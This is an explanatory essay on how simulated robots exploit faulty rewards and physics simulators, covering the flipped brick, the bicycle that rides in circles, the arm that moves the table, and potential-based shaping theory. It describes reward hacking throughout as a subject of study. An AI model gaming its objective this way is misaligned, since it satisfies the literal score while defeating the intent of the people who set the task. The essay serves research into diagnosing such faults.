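# How simulated robots exploit physics simulators and shaped rewards

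## How a robot is trained in simulation, and what stands in for what

In robot learning, an algorithm works out by trial and error how a robot should move. Much of this happens in a physics simulator, software that computes how a modelled body moves when its motors push and objects collide. The algorithm tries many ways of controlling the simulated robot, scores them and keeps what scores well. Sometimes the highest-scoring behaviour is useless, which can happen because of a flaw in the score or in the simulated physics.

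Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another, with an intermediate bonus for grasping. Their code computed the bonus from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe virtual soft robots that crossed the floor by vibrating. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between two updates and the simulator then pushed them back out, which gave the robots energy that a real floor would not supply.

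### The training loop

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it senses to what it does. Training runs the policy through one short cycle repeatedly. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a reaching task simple enough to show every part of that cycle. A simulated Fetch arm with seven joints has to move its gripper to a random point nearby.

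Each turn begins with an observation. The task's documentation, Farama's *Reach*, lists ten numbers for the position and velocity of the gripper and its fingers, plus the coordinates of the gripper and the target. The policy uses these to compute an action of four numbers. Three shift the gripper along the three axes, and the fourth is for the fingers and has no effect in this task. The simulator holds the action fixed while it advances the physics by 20 time steps of 0.002 seconds, so the policy acts 25 times a second. Then the code returns a reward, a single number that depends on where the gripper has ended up. After 50 turns, or two simulated seconds and a thousand physics updates, the episode ends and another starts with a new target.

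The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at turn *t* by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over everything random, such as the starting position and the target. A larger γ gives later rewards more weight. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found γ = 0.97 helpful for teaching humanoid robots to walk at a commanded speed. At that value, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one.

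The last step is to improve the policy. Popov and colleagues used an algorithm that trains two networks together. One, the critic, learns from stored experience to predict the return that follows a given action in a given state. The other is the policy, and the algorithm shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that raises the critic's prediction. The arm then gathers more experience with the changed policy, and the process repeats for millions of turns. Other algorithms find the direction of improvement differently, but the reward still defines the task.

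Evolutionary search serves the same purpose with a simpler procedure. The researcher writes a fitness function that scores each candidate. For a legged robot, Lehman and colleagues suggest scoring the distance it walks before it falls. The program copies the high scorers, alters the copies at random, scores the altered copies and repeats. Fitness replaces the return, and selection replaces policy improvement. Evolutionary experiments often vary the robot's body along with its controller, so the search can find exploits that depend on body shape as well as movement. The vibrating soft robots, for example, depended on having very few cells.

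### Why train in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of practice. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm needed just under ten million turns to learn stacking from scratch. At 50 milliseconds a turn, that is nearly 140 hours of continuous movement. They considered this a good result because sixteen real arms could do that much between them in less than ten hours.

A simulator can run faster than real time and simulate thousands of robots at once. Seo and colleagues train humanoid walking in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and they have run policies trained with their recipe on two models of real humanoid robot. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) reached their target for a similar walking task in about 46 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, not counting start-up and compilation. They did part of the training inside a learned model of the robot and have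 so far tested the result only in simulation. Their simulator runs 4096 robots in parallel, each acting 50 times a second, so one turn of the loop yields about 82 seconds of combined robot experience.

Simulation is also cheaper and safer than training on a real robot. An untrained policy makes the robot thrash about, but a fall in simulation doesn't damage any hardware. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add that collecting real-world data requires hardware and people to supervise it, and that simulated experiments, unlike real ones, can be repeated exactly.

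The real robot is still part of the process. Seo and colleagues describe the usual routine as a cycle of training in simulation, running the policy on hardware, finding the simulator's errors, correcting them and training again. Fast training matters to them mainly because this cycle must be repeated several times.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

The reaching task can use either of two rewards. The sparse reward is 0 when the gripper is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise, so moving closer doesn't change the reward until the gripper is within that range. The dense reward is the negative of the distance to the target in metres, so it rises as the gripper gets closer. This is a simple case of shaping, which means rewarding partial progress to make learning easier.

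A worked example shows what each reward does. Suppose the target is 15 cm away and the gripper, whenever it moves, covers 1.5 cm per turn. Over 50 turns, without discounting, four policies would earn these returns:

| What the gripper does | Sparse return | Distance-based return |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | −50 | −7.5 |
| Stops 6 cm short and stays there | −50 | −3.2 |
| Goes straight to the target | −6 | −0.7 |
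| Waits 40 turns, then goes to the target | −46 | −6.7 |

Under the sparse reward, stopping 6 cm short of the target earns the same reward as never moving. An algorithm whose early, random movements never come within 5 cm of the target gets −50 every time, so it has no differences in reward to learn from. The distance-based reward scores stopping 6 cm short higher than never moving, which is the reason for shaping.

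Reaching is too easy to test that case. Plappert and colleagues found that all four of their set-ups solved it, and that even partly broken code sometimes did. Stacking is a better test. Popov and colleagues' arm made no progress when they rewarded only the finished stack and started every episode with both bricks on the table. It learned the full task once they also rewarded approaching the first brick, grasping it and carrying it towards the second.

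But shaping also changes how training ranks behaviours. In the table, the distance-based reward ranks stopping 6 cm short above waiting and then arriving, although only the policy that arrives completes the task. This does no harm in the example, because going straight to the target scores higher than both. Shaping causes problems when an unwanted behaviour scores highest, or scores high enough that the search settles on it. Popov and colleagues warn that a shaping reward typically changes the solution to the optimisation problem, and that on complex tasks a small mistake in the shaping reward can make learning fail completely.

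Shaped rewards don't always lead to faster learning than sparse ones. Plappert and colleagues also tried hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt as if the place the robot happened to reach had been the goal. With this technique, sparse rewards generally worked better than dense ones. They attribute this partly to dense rewards pushing the policy towards one particular strategy. For example, a robot hand may need to grip an object properly before turning it, but a reward for closeness to the final pose favours turning it at once.

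### Two substitutions

R is the reward in the code, and P is the physics in the simulator. Training looks for a policy π that maximises J(π; R, P), its expected total reward under R and P. The designer wants a policy that does well on J(π; R*, P*), where R* is the true goal and P* is the physics of the real world. R stands in for R* because an instruction like "stack the bricks properly" is hard to put into code without leaving something out. P stands in for P* because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. An exploit is a policy that scores high on J(π; R, P) and low on J(π; R*, P*).

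Two bodies of theory each cover half of this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards under the same physics. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some two policies π and π′ exist that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two rewards for the reaching task are hackable in this sense, as the policy that stops short and the policy that waits demonstrate. It's a strict test, since one such pair of policies is enough, whether or not training would ever find them. Aljalbout and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the reward fixed, change the physics, and define a policy's performance gap as the absolute difference between its expected return in simulation and its expected return in reality. A simulated robot is exposed to both errors at once, so it helps to look at the mixed scores too,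 where only one of the two stand-ins has been swapped for the real thing:

| | Coded reward, simulated physics: J(π; R, P) | True goal, simulated physics: J(π; R*, P) | Coded reward, real physics: J(π; R, P*) | True goal, real physics: J(π; R*, P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped block | high | low | high | low |
| Vibrating soft robot | high | high | low | low |

Only the first column comes from the experiments. The other entries are inferences from how each exploit works. A real arm can also tip a brick over, and the same faulty formula would reward it, so the substitution of R for R* failed. The soft robot does cover ground inside its simulator, so its score is accurate if the goal is to cover ground. But its motion depends on a floor that adds energy, so the substitution of P for P* failed.

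Specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, is behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the training environment as part of the specification, so their definition covers policies that rely on a simulator bug as well as those that rely on a badly written reward. That is reasonable, but the difference between the two matters to anyone who has to fix the problem. Lehman and colleagues separate their anecdotes about misspecified fitness functions from those about bugs in software or hardware. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate faults, each with its own check.

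A reward exploit is specification gaming that uses a fault in the reward and would be physically possible on a real robot. A simulator exploit is behaviour that earns reward only because the simulated physics is wrong. Fixing one kind of fault doesn't fix the other. The arm would still earn reward for flipping the brick in a perfect simulator, and the soft robot would still earn it for vibrating even if distance travelled were measured perfectly. A single policy can use both kinds of fault.

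A simulator exploit is also narrower than the reality gap, which is the difference between a policy's behavior in simulation and on the real robot. (Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments and "performance gap" for its effect on a policy. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines its "sim-to-real gap" as the policy's simulated score minus its real score.) Every policy that moves to hardware meets some gap. Simulators rarely model the battery, for instance, so a robot that accelerates hard may get less torque than it did in simulation and fall short of the intended motion. Such a policy has learned the right skill from a slightly inaccurate model, whereas a policy that exploits the simulator gets its score from the error and would score little or nothing without it.

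Training is biased towards finding such errors. A simulator will have many small errors, some of which make a task harder and some easier. An algorithm that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to keep behaviour that benefits from the errors that make the task easier. Lehman and colleagues make a related point about fitness functions, that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the outcome the researcher intended.

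The definitions of gaming do not require intent. The update rule shifts parameters towards whatever raises the estimated return, and it contains neither R* nor P*. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that "cheat", but they also say that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They also point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. If so, a reward or simulator that worked with one algorithm can fail with a stronger one, even if it has not changed.

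## The flipped block: a bonus built on a false assumption

Popov and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose learning algorithm could master a hard manipulation task with a realistic amount of practice. They mention the flipped brick in part of one sentence, as one of several problems they had while designing the reward. It has since become a standard example of specification gaming, and retellings have changed how it is described. Readers can use the reward formulas in the paper's appendix to check the retellings and estimate how much reward the flip earned.

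### The task and its reward

The simulated arm closely matches a real Jaco arm from Kinova Robotics in the researchers' lab. It has nine degrees of freedom, six in the arm's joints and three in the fingers. The simulator is MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The bricks are Lego Duplo, and both normally start on the table. The policy receives the joints' angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the "pinch site", roughly where the fingertips would meet if they closed. It outputs nine joint velocities. An episode lasts 150 turns of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

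The researchers also trained the two halves of the task separately. A sparse reward was enough to teach the arm to lift a brick, and enough to teach it to stack a brick that started in the gripper, because random movements sometimes succeeded at each. Random movements almost never complete both halves in a row, so for the full task the researchers added bonuses:

| Stage | What the code checks | Reward per turn |
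|---|---|---|
| Reach | The pinch site is inside an imaginary box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick's centre is close to where it would sit on the second brick | 1.0 |

On each turn, the arm receives only the bonus for the most advanced stage it has reached, and it keeps receiving that bonus as long as the stage's condition holds. An arm that lifts the brick and then does nothing else receives 0.25 on every remaining turn.

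In the fullest version of the reward, two smooth terms fill in the gaps between stages. Once the brick is up, the arm earns

0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − tanh²(w·d))

where d is the distance from the brick to its place on top of the other one and w is a constant that sets how quickly the bonus fades with distance. The payment climbs from 0.25 towards 0.5 as the brick gets closer. A similar term, worth up to 0.125, draws the hand towards the brick at the start.

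The researchers trained ten agents under each version of the reward. When they rewarded only grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. With an added bonus for reaching, it learned to grasp much sooner but then made no further progress. Only the version with the smooth terms led to stacking when every episode began with both bricks on the table.

The researchers state the assumption behind the grasp bonus beside it: a brick 3 cm above the table is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The code awards the bonus by comparing one height with one threshold, without checking the fingers.

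A brick's top, centre and underside are at different heights, however, so the programmer has to pick one point to measure. The choice hardly matters while the brick stays upright, since the points rise and fall together and a suitable threshold can allow for the difference. But once the brick turns over, the underside is on top. Simulated tasks still rely on choices like this. ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, for example, defines success in its peg-insertion task as having the white end of the peg within 1.5 cm of the centre of the box, so measuring from the other end would define a different task.

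### How the reward failed

Popov and colleagues list three unexpected failures they saw while designing these bonuses. In one, the bonuses for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Any grip that lifts the brick passes the height test. Fingers wrapped around the underside, for example, would earn the full 0.25 but then get in the way when the robot had to place the brick on the other one.

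In another case, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Presumably the brick had to drop below the height threshold on its way down, so for a few turns the arm would have earned neither reward. Suppose this gap lasts five turns. The arm then loses at most 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 by lowering the brick, and each turn with a finished stack earns 0.75 more than holding it, so two such turns more than make up the loss. An algorithm with some finished stacks in its stored experience should learn to cross the gap. But if the arm has never finished a stack, lowering the brick only ever reduces the reward in the critic's training data.

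In both of these cases the arm was holding the brick, as the bonus was meant to ensure. In the flip, the arm received the bonus for something that wasn't a grasp. The researchers write that the arm turned the brick over because of "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

### Competing accounts of the flip

Popov and colleagues don't say which point was the wrong one, but Krakovna and colleagues do in their 2020 post, the version most readers will have seen. They describe a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, given while the arm isn't touching the block. That sounds as if the reward increased with the height of the face. If it did, it would be odd for the arm to stop after turning the block over on the table, because lifting the upturned block onto the other one would have earned more.

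Krakovna later corrected the description. The arm received a fixed bonus once the block's bottom face was more than 3 cm high, so stacking the block upside down would have been harder and earned the same bonus. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list of cases behind the post, also describes a threshold. DeepMind's page still has the original wording.

The fixed bonus is the best supported of these accounts. It matches the published formula, which gives a reward of 0.25 for grasping at any height above 3 cm. None of the four reward functions in the appendix rewards height itself or depends on whether the arm is touching the brick.

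I would be less sure about the bottom face if I had only the formula, which uses "the height of brick 1 above the table" without naming a point on the brick.

  

Only Krakovna's account gives this detail, but it fits the clause about a wrong reference point, since turning a brick over raises its underside by about the height of the brick. The 3 cm figure is slightly uncertain for the failed run, because the researchers were still changing the reward and may have used another threshold. They also don't give the brick's dimensions, which determine whether an upturned one would clear 3 cm.

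Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. The published test for a finished stack is looser. It checks where the first brick's centre is relative to the second brick, but not which way up the first brick is or whether the arm has let go. Whether an upside-down brick would pass depends on tolerances that Popov and colleagues don't report. A person judging the result can also be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that appeared to grasp an object by hovering between it and the camera.

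### What the flip was worth

Popov and colleagues don't report the reward values for the failed run, so the figures below are illustrative. They are based on the version of the reward that includes only the grasping and stacking bonuses, and on the assumption that the robot keeps receiving the grasp bonus for an upturned brick. The timings are invented.

| What the arm does in 150 turns | Return without discounting |
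|---|---|
| Never lifts or flips the brick | 0 |
| Lifts the brick by turn 30 and holds it | 120 × 0.25 = 30 |
| Flips the brick by turn 20 and leaves it | 130 × 0.25 = 32.5 |
| Stacks the brick by turn 60 | at least 90 × 1 = 90 |

Flipping the brick earns slightly more than grasping it properly, because it's quicker, but little more than a third of what stacking earns. The smooth terms don't reverse this, because they could at most double the reward for an upturned brick, to 65. The actual results support this, since policies that stacked reliably had average returns above 100.

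Discounting could change the ranking, because the reward for stacking arrives later. Popov and colleagues include a discount factor γ in their objective but don't give its value. At γ = 0.99, the flip in the table is worth about 15 and the 90 turns with a finished stack about 33. At γ = 0.95, the flip is worth about 1.8 and the finished stack about 0.9, so a learner that discounts this heavily could prefer the flip even after discovering stacking. With γ close to 1, stacking is the better policy even under the faulty reward, but a learner that hasn't discovered it yet can get stuck on the flip.

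The remedy depends on whether flipping is the highest-scoring behaviour or a trap. If it had been the highest-scoring behaviour, more practice or a better search would only have made the arm more likely to settle on it. The researchers would have had to change which behaviour scored highest, for example by raising the reward for stacking. In a trap, raising that reward has no effect until the arm first finishes a stack, because the arm has never received it.

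Correcting the reference point removes the flip but doesn't teach the arm to stack. The agents that received bonuses for reaching and grasping got stuck at grasping, which earns the same 0.25 per turn. They needed a way to discover that a finished stack earns a larger reward. For the same reason, although potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays unchanged, that guarantee doesn't determine what a learner will do if it never finds that policy.

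Given these numbers, an algorithm that explored well enough to find stacking would stop flipping the block. This qualifies Krakovna and colleagues' warning that a better algorithm may find exploits that a poorer one misses.

### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also tried changing where episodes begin, which can get the arm to a finished stack without any bonus. In the simpler version, they started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper and others with both bricks on the table. Agents still learned nothing from the sparse reward, but all the shaped rewards worked better than before, and some agents could now solve the full task with only the grasp bonus.

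The other version used a controller that had already been trained. For each episode, the program picked a random number of turns between one and the number the task normally takes, ran the controller for that long and then handed over to the learner. Some handovers came when the brick was almost in place, so random movements had a fair chance of finishing the stack. The critic then learned to predict a high return from the states just before the end. Its training target for each turn was the reward on that turn plus its own discounted prediction for the next, so the higher predictions spread backwards from lowering the brick to carrying it and then to picking it up.

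With these starting states and the sparse reward alone, every agent learned a robust policy within 1 million turns, or less than an hour of practice on sixteen arms. Shaped learning from scratch took just under 10 million turns. An upturned brick on the table gets no sparse reward, because there is no longer a bonus for height.

However, this approach requires a controller that can already do much of the task. Popov and colleagues suggest a human demonstrator or a previously trained policy. The million turns are the learner's own and presumably exclude any practice that went into the controller. If that controller learned from shaped rewards, its designers had to get those rewards right first.

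In simulated tests from 1000 random starting positions, the finished policies grasped the brick 99.2% of the time, stacked a brick already in the gripper 98.2% of the time and completed the full task 95.5% of the time. Popov and colleagues don't specify which rewards and starting states produced the tested policies. The results do show that the team overcame the flipping fault during development.

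### The arm that moved the table

Another way to avoid shaping is hindsight experience replay, which treats failed attempts as successes at a different goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues proposed it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) as a way to learn from sparse rewards without complicated reward engineering, and tested it on pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks.

A sparse reward can still be wrong. In 2018 Chopra reported a problem with FetchPush-v0, a simulated task in which a Fetch arm must slide a block to a target position on a table. According to the summary in *Specification Gaming Examples*, an arm trained with hindsight experience replay reached the goal by moving the table.

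The reward makes this possible because it depends on the block's position in global coordinates, which stay fixed when the table moves. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* explains that pushing uses, by default, the same kind of sparse reward as the reaching task. Farama Foundation's *Push* documents later versions, in which the block has to be within 5 cm of the target. Suppose the block starts 12 cm from the target and the arm shoves the table 8 cm toward the target, carrying the block with it. The block is now 4 cm from the target, and the reward is the same as if the arm had pushed the block 8 cm across a stationary table.

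Hindsight experience replay may have made the behaviour easier to learn, because it would store any shove that moved the block as a successful delivery to wherever the block ended up. This is an inference from how the method works, since the one-sentence summary doesn't describe how the arm learned the behaviour.

It's also unclear whether this exploited the reward or the simulator. A real arm can push a light table that isn't bolted down, and it would earn the same reward for doing so, which would make this a reward exploit. If the table moved only because the simulator handled the contact badly, it was a simulator exploit. Measuring the block's position relative to the table would stop the arm from earning reward by moving the table, whatever made it move. Fixing the table in place would work only if the simulator then kept it there.

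Krakovna and colleagues observe that most false assumptions in a task specification are details the designer never thought of. The assumption that a table will stay in place seems to be one of these. Popov and colleagues did write down their assumption about the lifted brick, but it still depended on measuring the right point.

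## Progress bonuses that can be collected again and again

Popov and colleagues' grasp bonus rewarded the arm on every turn that the brick stayed up. A designer can instead reward progress, for example with a fixed bonus for every metre a robot moves closer to its goal. The robot then gets a useful signal from the first turn. But if there is no penalty for moving away, it can back up, return and collect the same bonus again.

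### A bicycle, a soccer player and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv's Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes the balancing half. The agent received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean into the turn. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and the agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

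Riding the bicycle to a goal needed more guidance, so the agent also earned a reward for moving towards the goal. Moving away carried no penalty, so the agent learned to ride in circles, earning the reward during the half of each circle that took it towards the goal. A real bicycle can also be ridden in circles, so the agent was exploiting the reward rather than a flaw in the simulator.

The other standard example is a simulated soccer player that earned a reward for touching the ball, so it stayed beside the ball and vibrated. The evidence for this anecdote is second-hand. Retellings credit David Andre and Astro Teller, who used evolutionary search to produce a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulation league, but neither *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) nor their longer preprint mentions a vibrating player.

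The scoring Andre and Teller did publish would have made vibrating nearly worthless. It includes small scores for getting near the ball and for kicking it, but a kick counts only if the ball then rolls out of kicking range. The preprint doesn't explain this rule, but it may be a response to a player that kept tapping the ball. Getting near the ball is worth at most a thousandth of a point and kicking at most a hundredth, while a win is worth 20 points more than a draw. They stress that once a team can score goals, the lesser scores have no appreciable effect. Their team won one match, drew one and lost one at RoboCup, and finished behind 17 other teams.

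Ceilings like these limit what an agent can gain from repetition, but among teams that never score a goal, survival still depends on the small scores. The ceilings can also be hard to set when nobody knows how large the real reward will be.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners and earned a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The total reward had no limit, and the agent's best policy became to circle and hit the same blocks over and over instead of finishing the race.

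### What a lap is worth

Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal and earns a bonus of 1 for every metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. The episode ends when it arrives, so riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 in total. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle 20 metres across, far from the goal, each lap of about 63 metres brings it 20 metres closer and then takes it 20 metres away again, which earns 20. After 50 laps it has earned as much as it would have by riding to the goal, and each further lap adds another 20.

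Discounting complicates this comparison, because a rider going straight collects the bonus about three times as fast. The table gives approximate returns from the bonus alone, for a rider at constant speed:

| Discount factor per metre ridden | Straight to the goal | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000 | grows without limit |
| 0.9999 | 950 | 3,200 |
| 0.999 | 630 | 320 |

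Circling is the best policy under the faulty bonus when discounting is weak. With stronger discounting, riding straight is better even under this bonus, and an agent that circles is stuck with a worse policy, perhaps because a steady turn is easier for it than holding a course. The same two explanations were possible for the flipped brick. Which one applied to the bicycle depends on the discount factor and on how the code measured progress.

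Subtracting 1 for every metre of retreat removes the gain if there is no discounting, since a lap then earns 20 − 20 = 0. With discounting, a small gain remains, because the penalty comes later than the reward and so counts for less. Suppose an agent steps back and forth between two places, receiving +1 on the way in and −1 on the way out. At γ = 0.99, one round trip is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

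### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes the profit exactly. They showed that some well-known bugs in shaping came from rewards that lacked this form. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. On each move from a state s to a state s′, the code adds

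F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. In the two-place example, with potentials of 0 and 1, the way in now pays 0.99 and the way out costs 1. Discounted by one turn, that cost is also 0.99, so the round trip is worth nothing.

The theorem says that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of T turns:

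[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This sum telescopes because each potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then in an episode that never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀).

The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, including which one is best. The shaped and unshaped rewards are therefore never hackable with respect to each other in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

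A shaping bonus can look odd on a single step even when the total is the same for every policy. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ = 0.99, a bicycle standing still 1,000 metres from the goal receives 0.99 × (−1000) + 1000 = 10 per step. Over an endless episode, these bonuses have a discounted total of 1,000. Every other policy that starts there also gets 1,000 from the shaping, whether it rides to the goal or circles.

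### Why other bonuses carry no guarantee

Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing further about the task, because any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best.

In outline, the argument is that if γ is below 1 and a shaping reward doesn't have this form, some two routes with the same length, start and end earn different amounts of shaping. Suppose route A earns 3 and route B earns 1, in a task where the true reward is 0 for route A and 1 for route B, with everything else equal. Route B is the right choice, but an algorithm that maximises the shaped reward would choose route A, because its total is 3 and route B's is 2.

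So a shaping reward needs the potential form to guarantee success on every task the designer might face, but a reward without it can still work on a given task. The distance-based reward for the reaching arm, for instance, was not a difference of potentials, but going straight to the target still earned the most. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

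The narrower guarantee is easier to use for a designer who doesn't yet know which policy is best, because a potential-based bonus doesn't have to be checked for harm. To check an arbitrary bonus, the designer has to know how much every competing behaviour earns.

### The grasp bonus as a potential

Applying the theorem can make Popov and colleagues' grasp bonus harmless. Let Φ be 0.25 when the brick passes the height test and 0 otherwise, and take γ = 0.99 as an illustrative value.

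| Event | Original bonus | Bonus as a potential |
|---|---|---|
| The brick passes the height test | 0.25 | 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.2475 |
| It still passes one turn later | 0.25 | 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025 |
| It stops passing | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Discounted total if it passes for ever | 25 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the later penalties have a discounted total of 0.0025 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.2475, which cancels the initial bonus. The discounted sum of the bonus and penalties is also zero if the arm later drops the brick.

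This is true of both an upturned brick and a properly grasped one. Even with the wrong reference point, the arm gains no reward overall from the flip, so flipping can't match the reward for stacking. But the arm receives 0.2475 at the moment of the flip and loses it gradually afterward, so the wrong reference point can still misdirect early training.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potential Φ added to its Q-values. Q-values are a learner's estimates of the return that follows each action in each state, like the critic's predictions. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and experience gradually corrects it. A good guess speeds up learning and a bad one can slow it down. The equivalence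 is clearest when the learner stores a separate Q-value for each state and action, because a neural network's starting values are harder to set.

### What the theorem leaves alone

Potential-based shaping preserves the underlying reward's ranking of policies, so if that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the mistake. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Under the benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling, these earned about as much as high-scoring learned policies. Potential-based shaping can't lower their ranking, because it would shift the return of a proper walk by the same amount.

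Adding a potential also doesn't correct a faulty measurement in the underlying reward. The arm that moved the table earned a sparse reward based on the block's global position, and it would still earn that reward with a potential added. An error in the potential itself does less damage, because it can misdirect the search but doesn't change which policy is best.

The theorem also holds when the simulator allows physically impossible movements, so a policy that is optimal only because the floor adds energy stays optimal. If Lehman and colleagues' soft robots had received a potential-based reward on top of their distance score, vibrating would still have had an advantage.

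The proof removes γ^T Φ(s_T) by letting the episode length T go to infinity, but Popov and colleagues' episodes last 150 turns. At γ = 0.99, an arm that ends the episode with the brick raised keeps 0.99^150 × 0.25, or about 0.055, of the shaping reward. Without discounting, it keeps the full 0.25. Both amounts are small compared with the reward for a finished stack. The leftover shaping reward can matter more when the robot's own behaviour ends the episode. For example, a walking robot might lunge towards its goal, reach a state with a potential of 10, and fall over on turn 50. If the fall ends the episode and the code makes no correction, the robot keeps about 6 points of shaping reward that it would have lost by staying upright or backing away.

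The usual correction is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the last step subtracts what the robot gained. Time limits can need different handling because many algorithms treat a time-out as an interruption and add the critic's prediction of the returns that would have followed. That prediction already accounts for the potential still to be subtracted, so setting the potential to zero as well would introduce an error.

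Putting the grasp bonus in potential form keeps the best policy unchanged but doesn't ensure that the arm finds it, so the arm could still fail to discover stacking.

### What happened on robots

Much of the early work on potential-based shaping used grid worlds and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that learning depended much less on the sizes of the shaping terms, which made them easier to tune.

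The theorem helps explain both findings. Multiplying a potential by ten gives another potential, so a badly chosen scale doesn't change which policy is best, whereas an ordinary bonus multiplied by ten can outweigh the task reward. A very large potential can still disrupt training, because the critic has to learn larger values. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on how well Φ predicts the value of a state.

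For someone training robots, easier tuning may matter more than speed. Even if each run takes only minutes, a designer who has to balance many terms against one another will need a lot of runs.

A more recent experiment uses a reward that comes close to a potential. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to do a barrel roll. One part of the reward is positive for each increment of roll in the right direction and negative for each increment back. Rolling the right way and then back by the same angle therefore gives no net reward from this part, as long as neither movement is too fast (and ignoring the missing γ).

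The condition about speed matters because the code caps the reward or penalty on each turn. Suppose the cap is 2 units. A robot that rolls forward 10 units in ten turns gains 10, then loses only 4 if it snaps back in two turns of 5 units each. It could repeat this for a net gain of 6 per cycle. Xing and colleagues report no such behaviour, but this invented example shows how an ordinary programming precaution can reopen a loophole that the designer had closed.

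They report that reinforcement learning alone failed to complete the roll. It succeeded under the same reward when a quarter of the stored experience came from a model predictive controller, a program that plans movements using a model of the robot. Penalizing backward movement had removed the obvious way to collect the progress bonus repeatedly, but the learner still needed examples of a successful roll. This fits what Popov and colleagues saw when they started episodes close to a finished stack.

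### Why walking rewards mostly take another form

If the potential Φ depended only on pose, a full barrel roll would earn nothing apart from the effect of discounting, because the robot ends in the pose it started from. Xing and colleagues' code avoids this by counting the total angle turned, so that being upright after the roll has a higher value than being upright before it.

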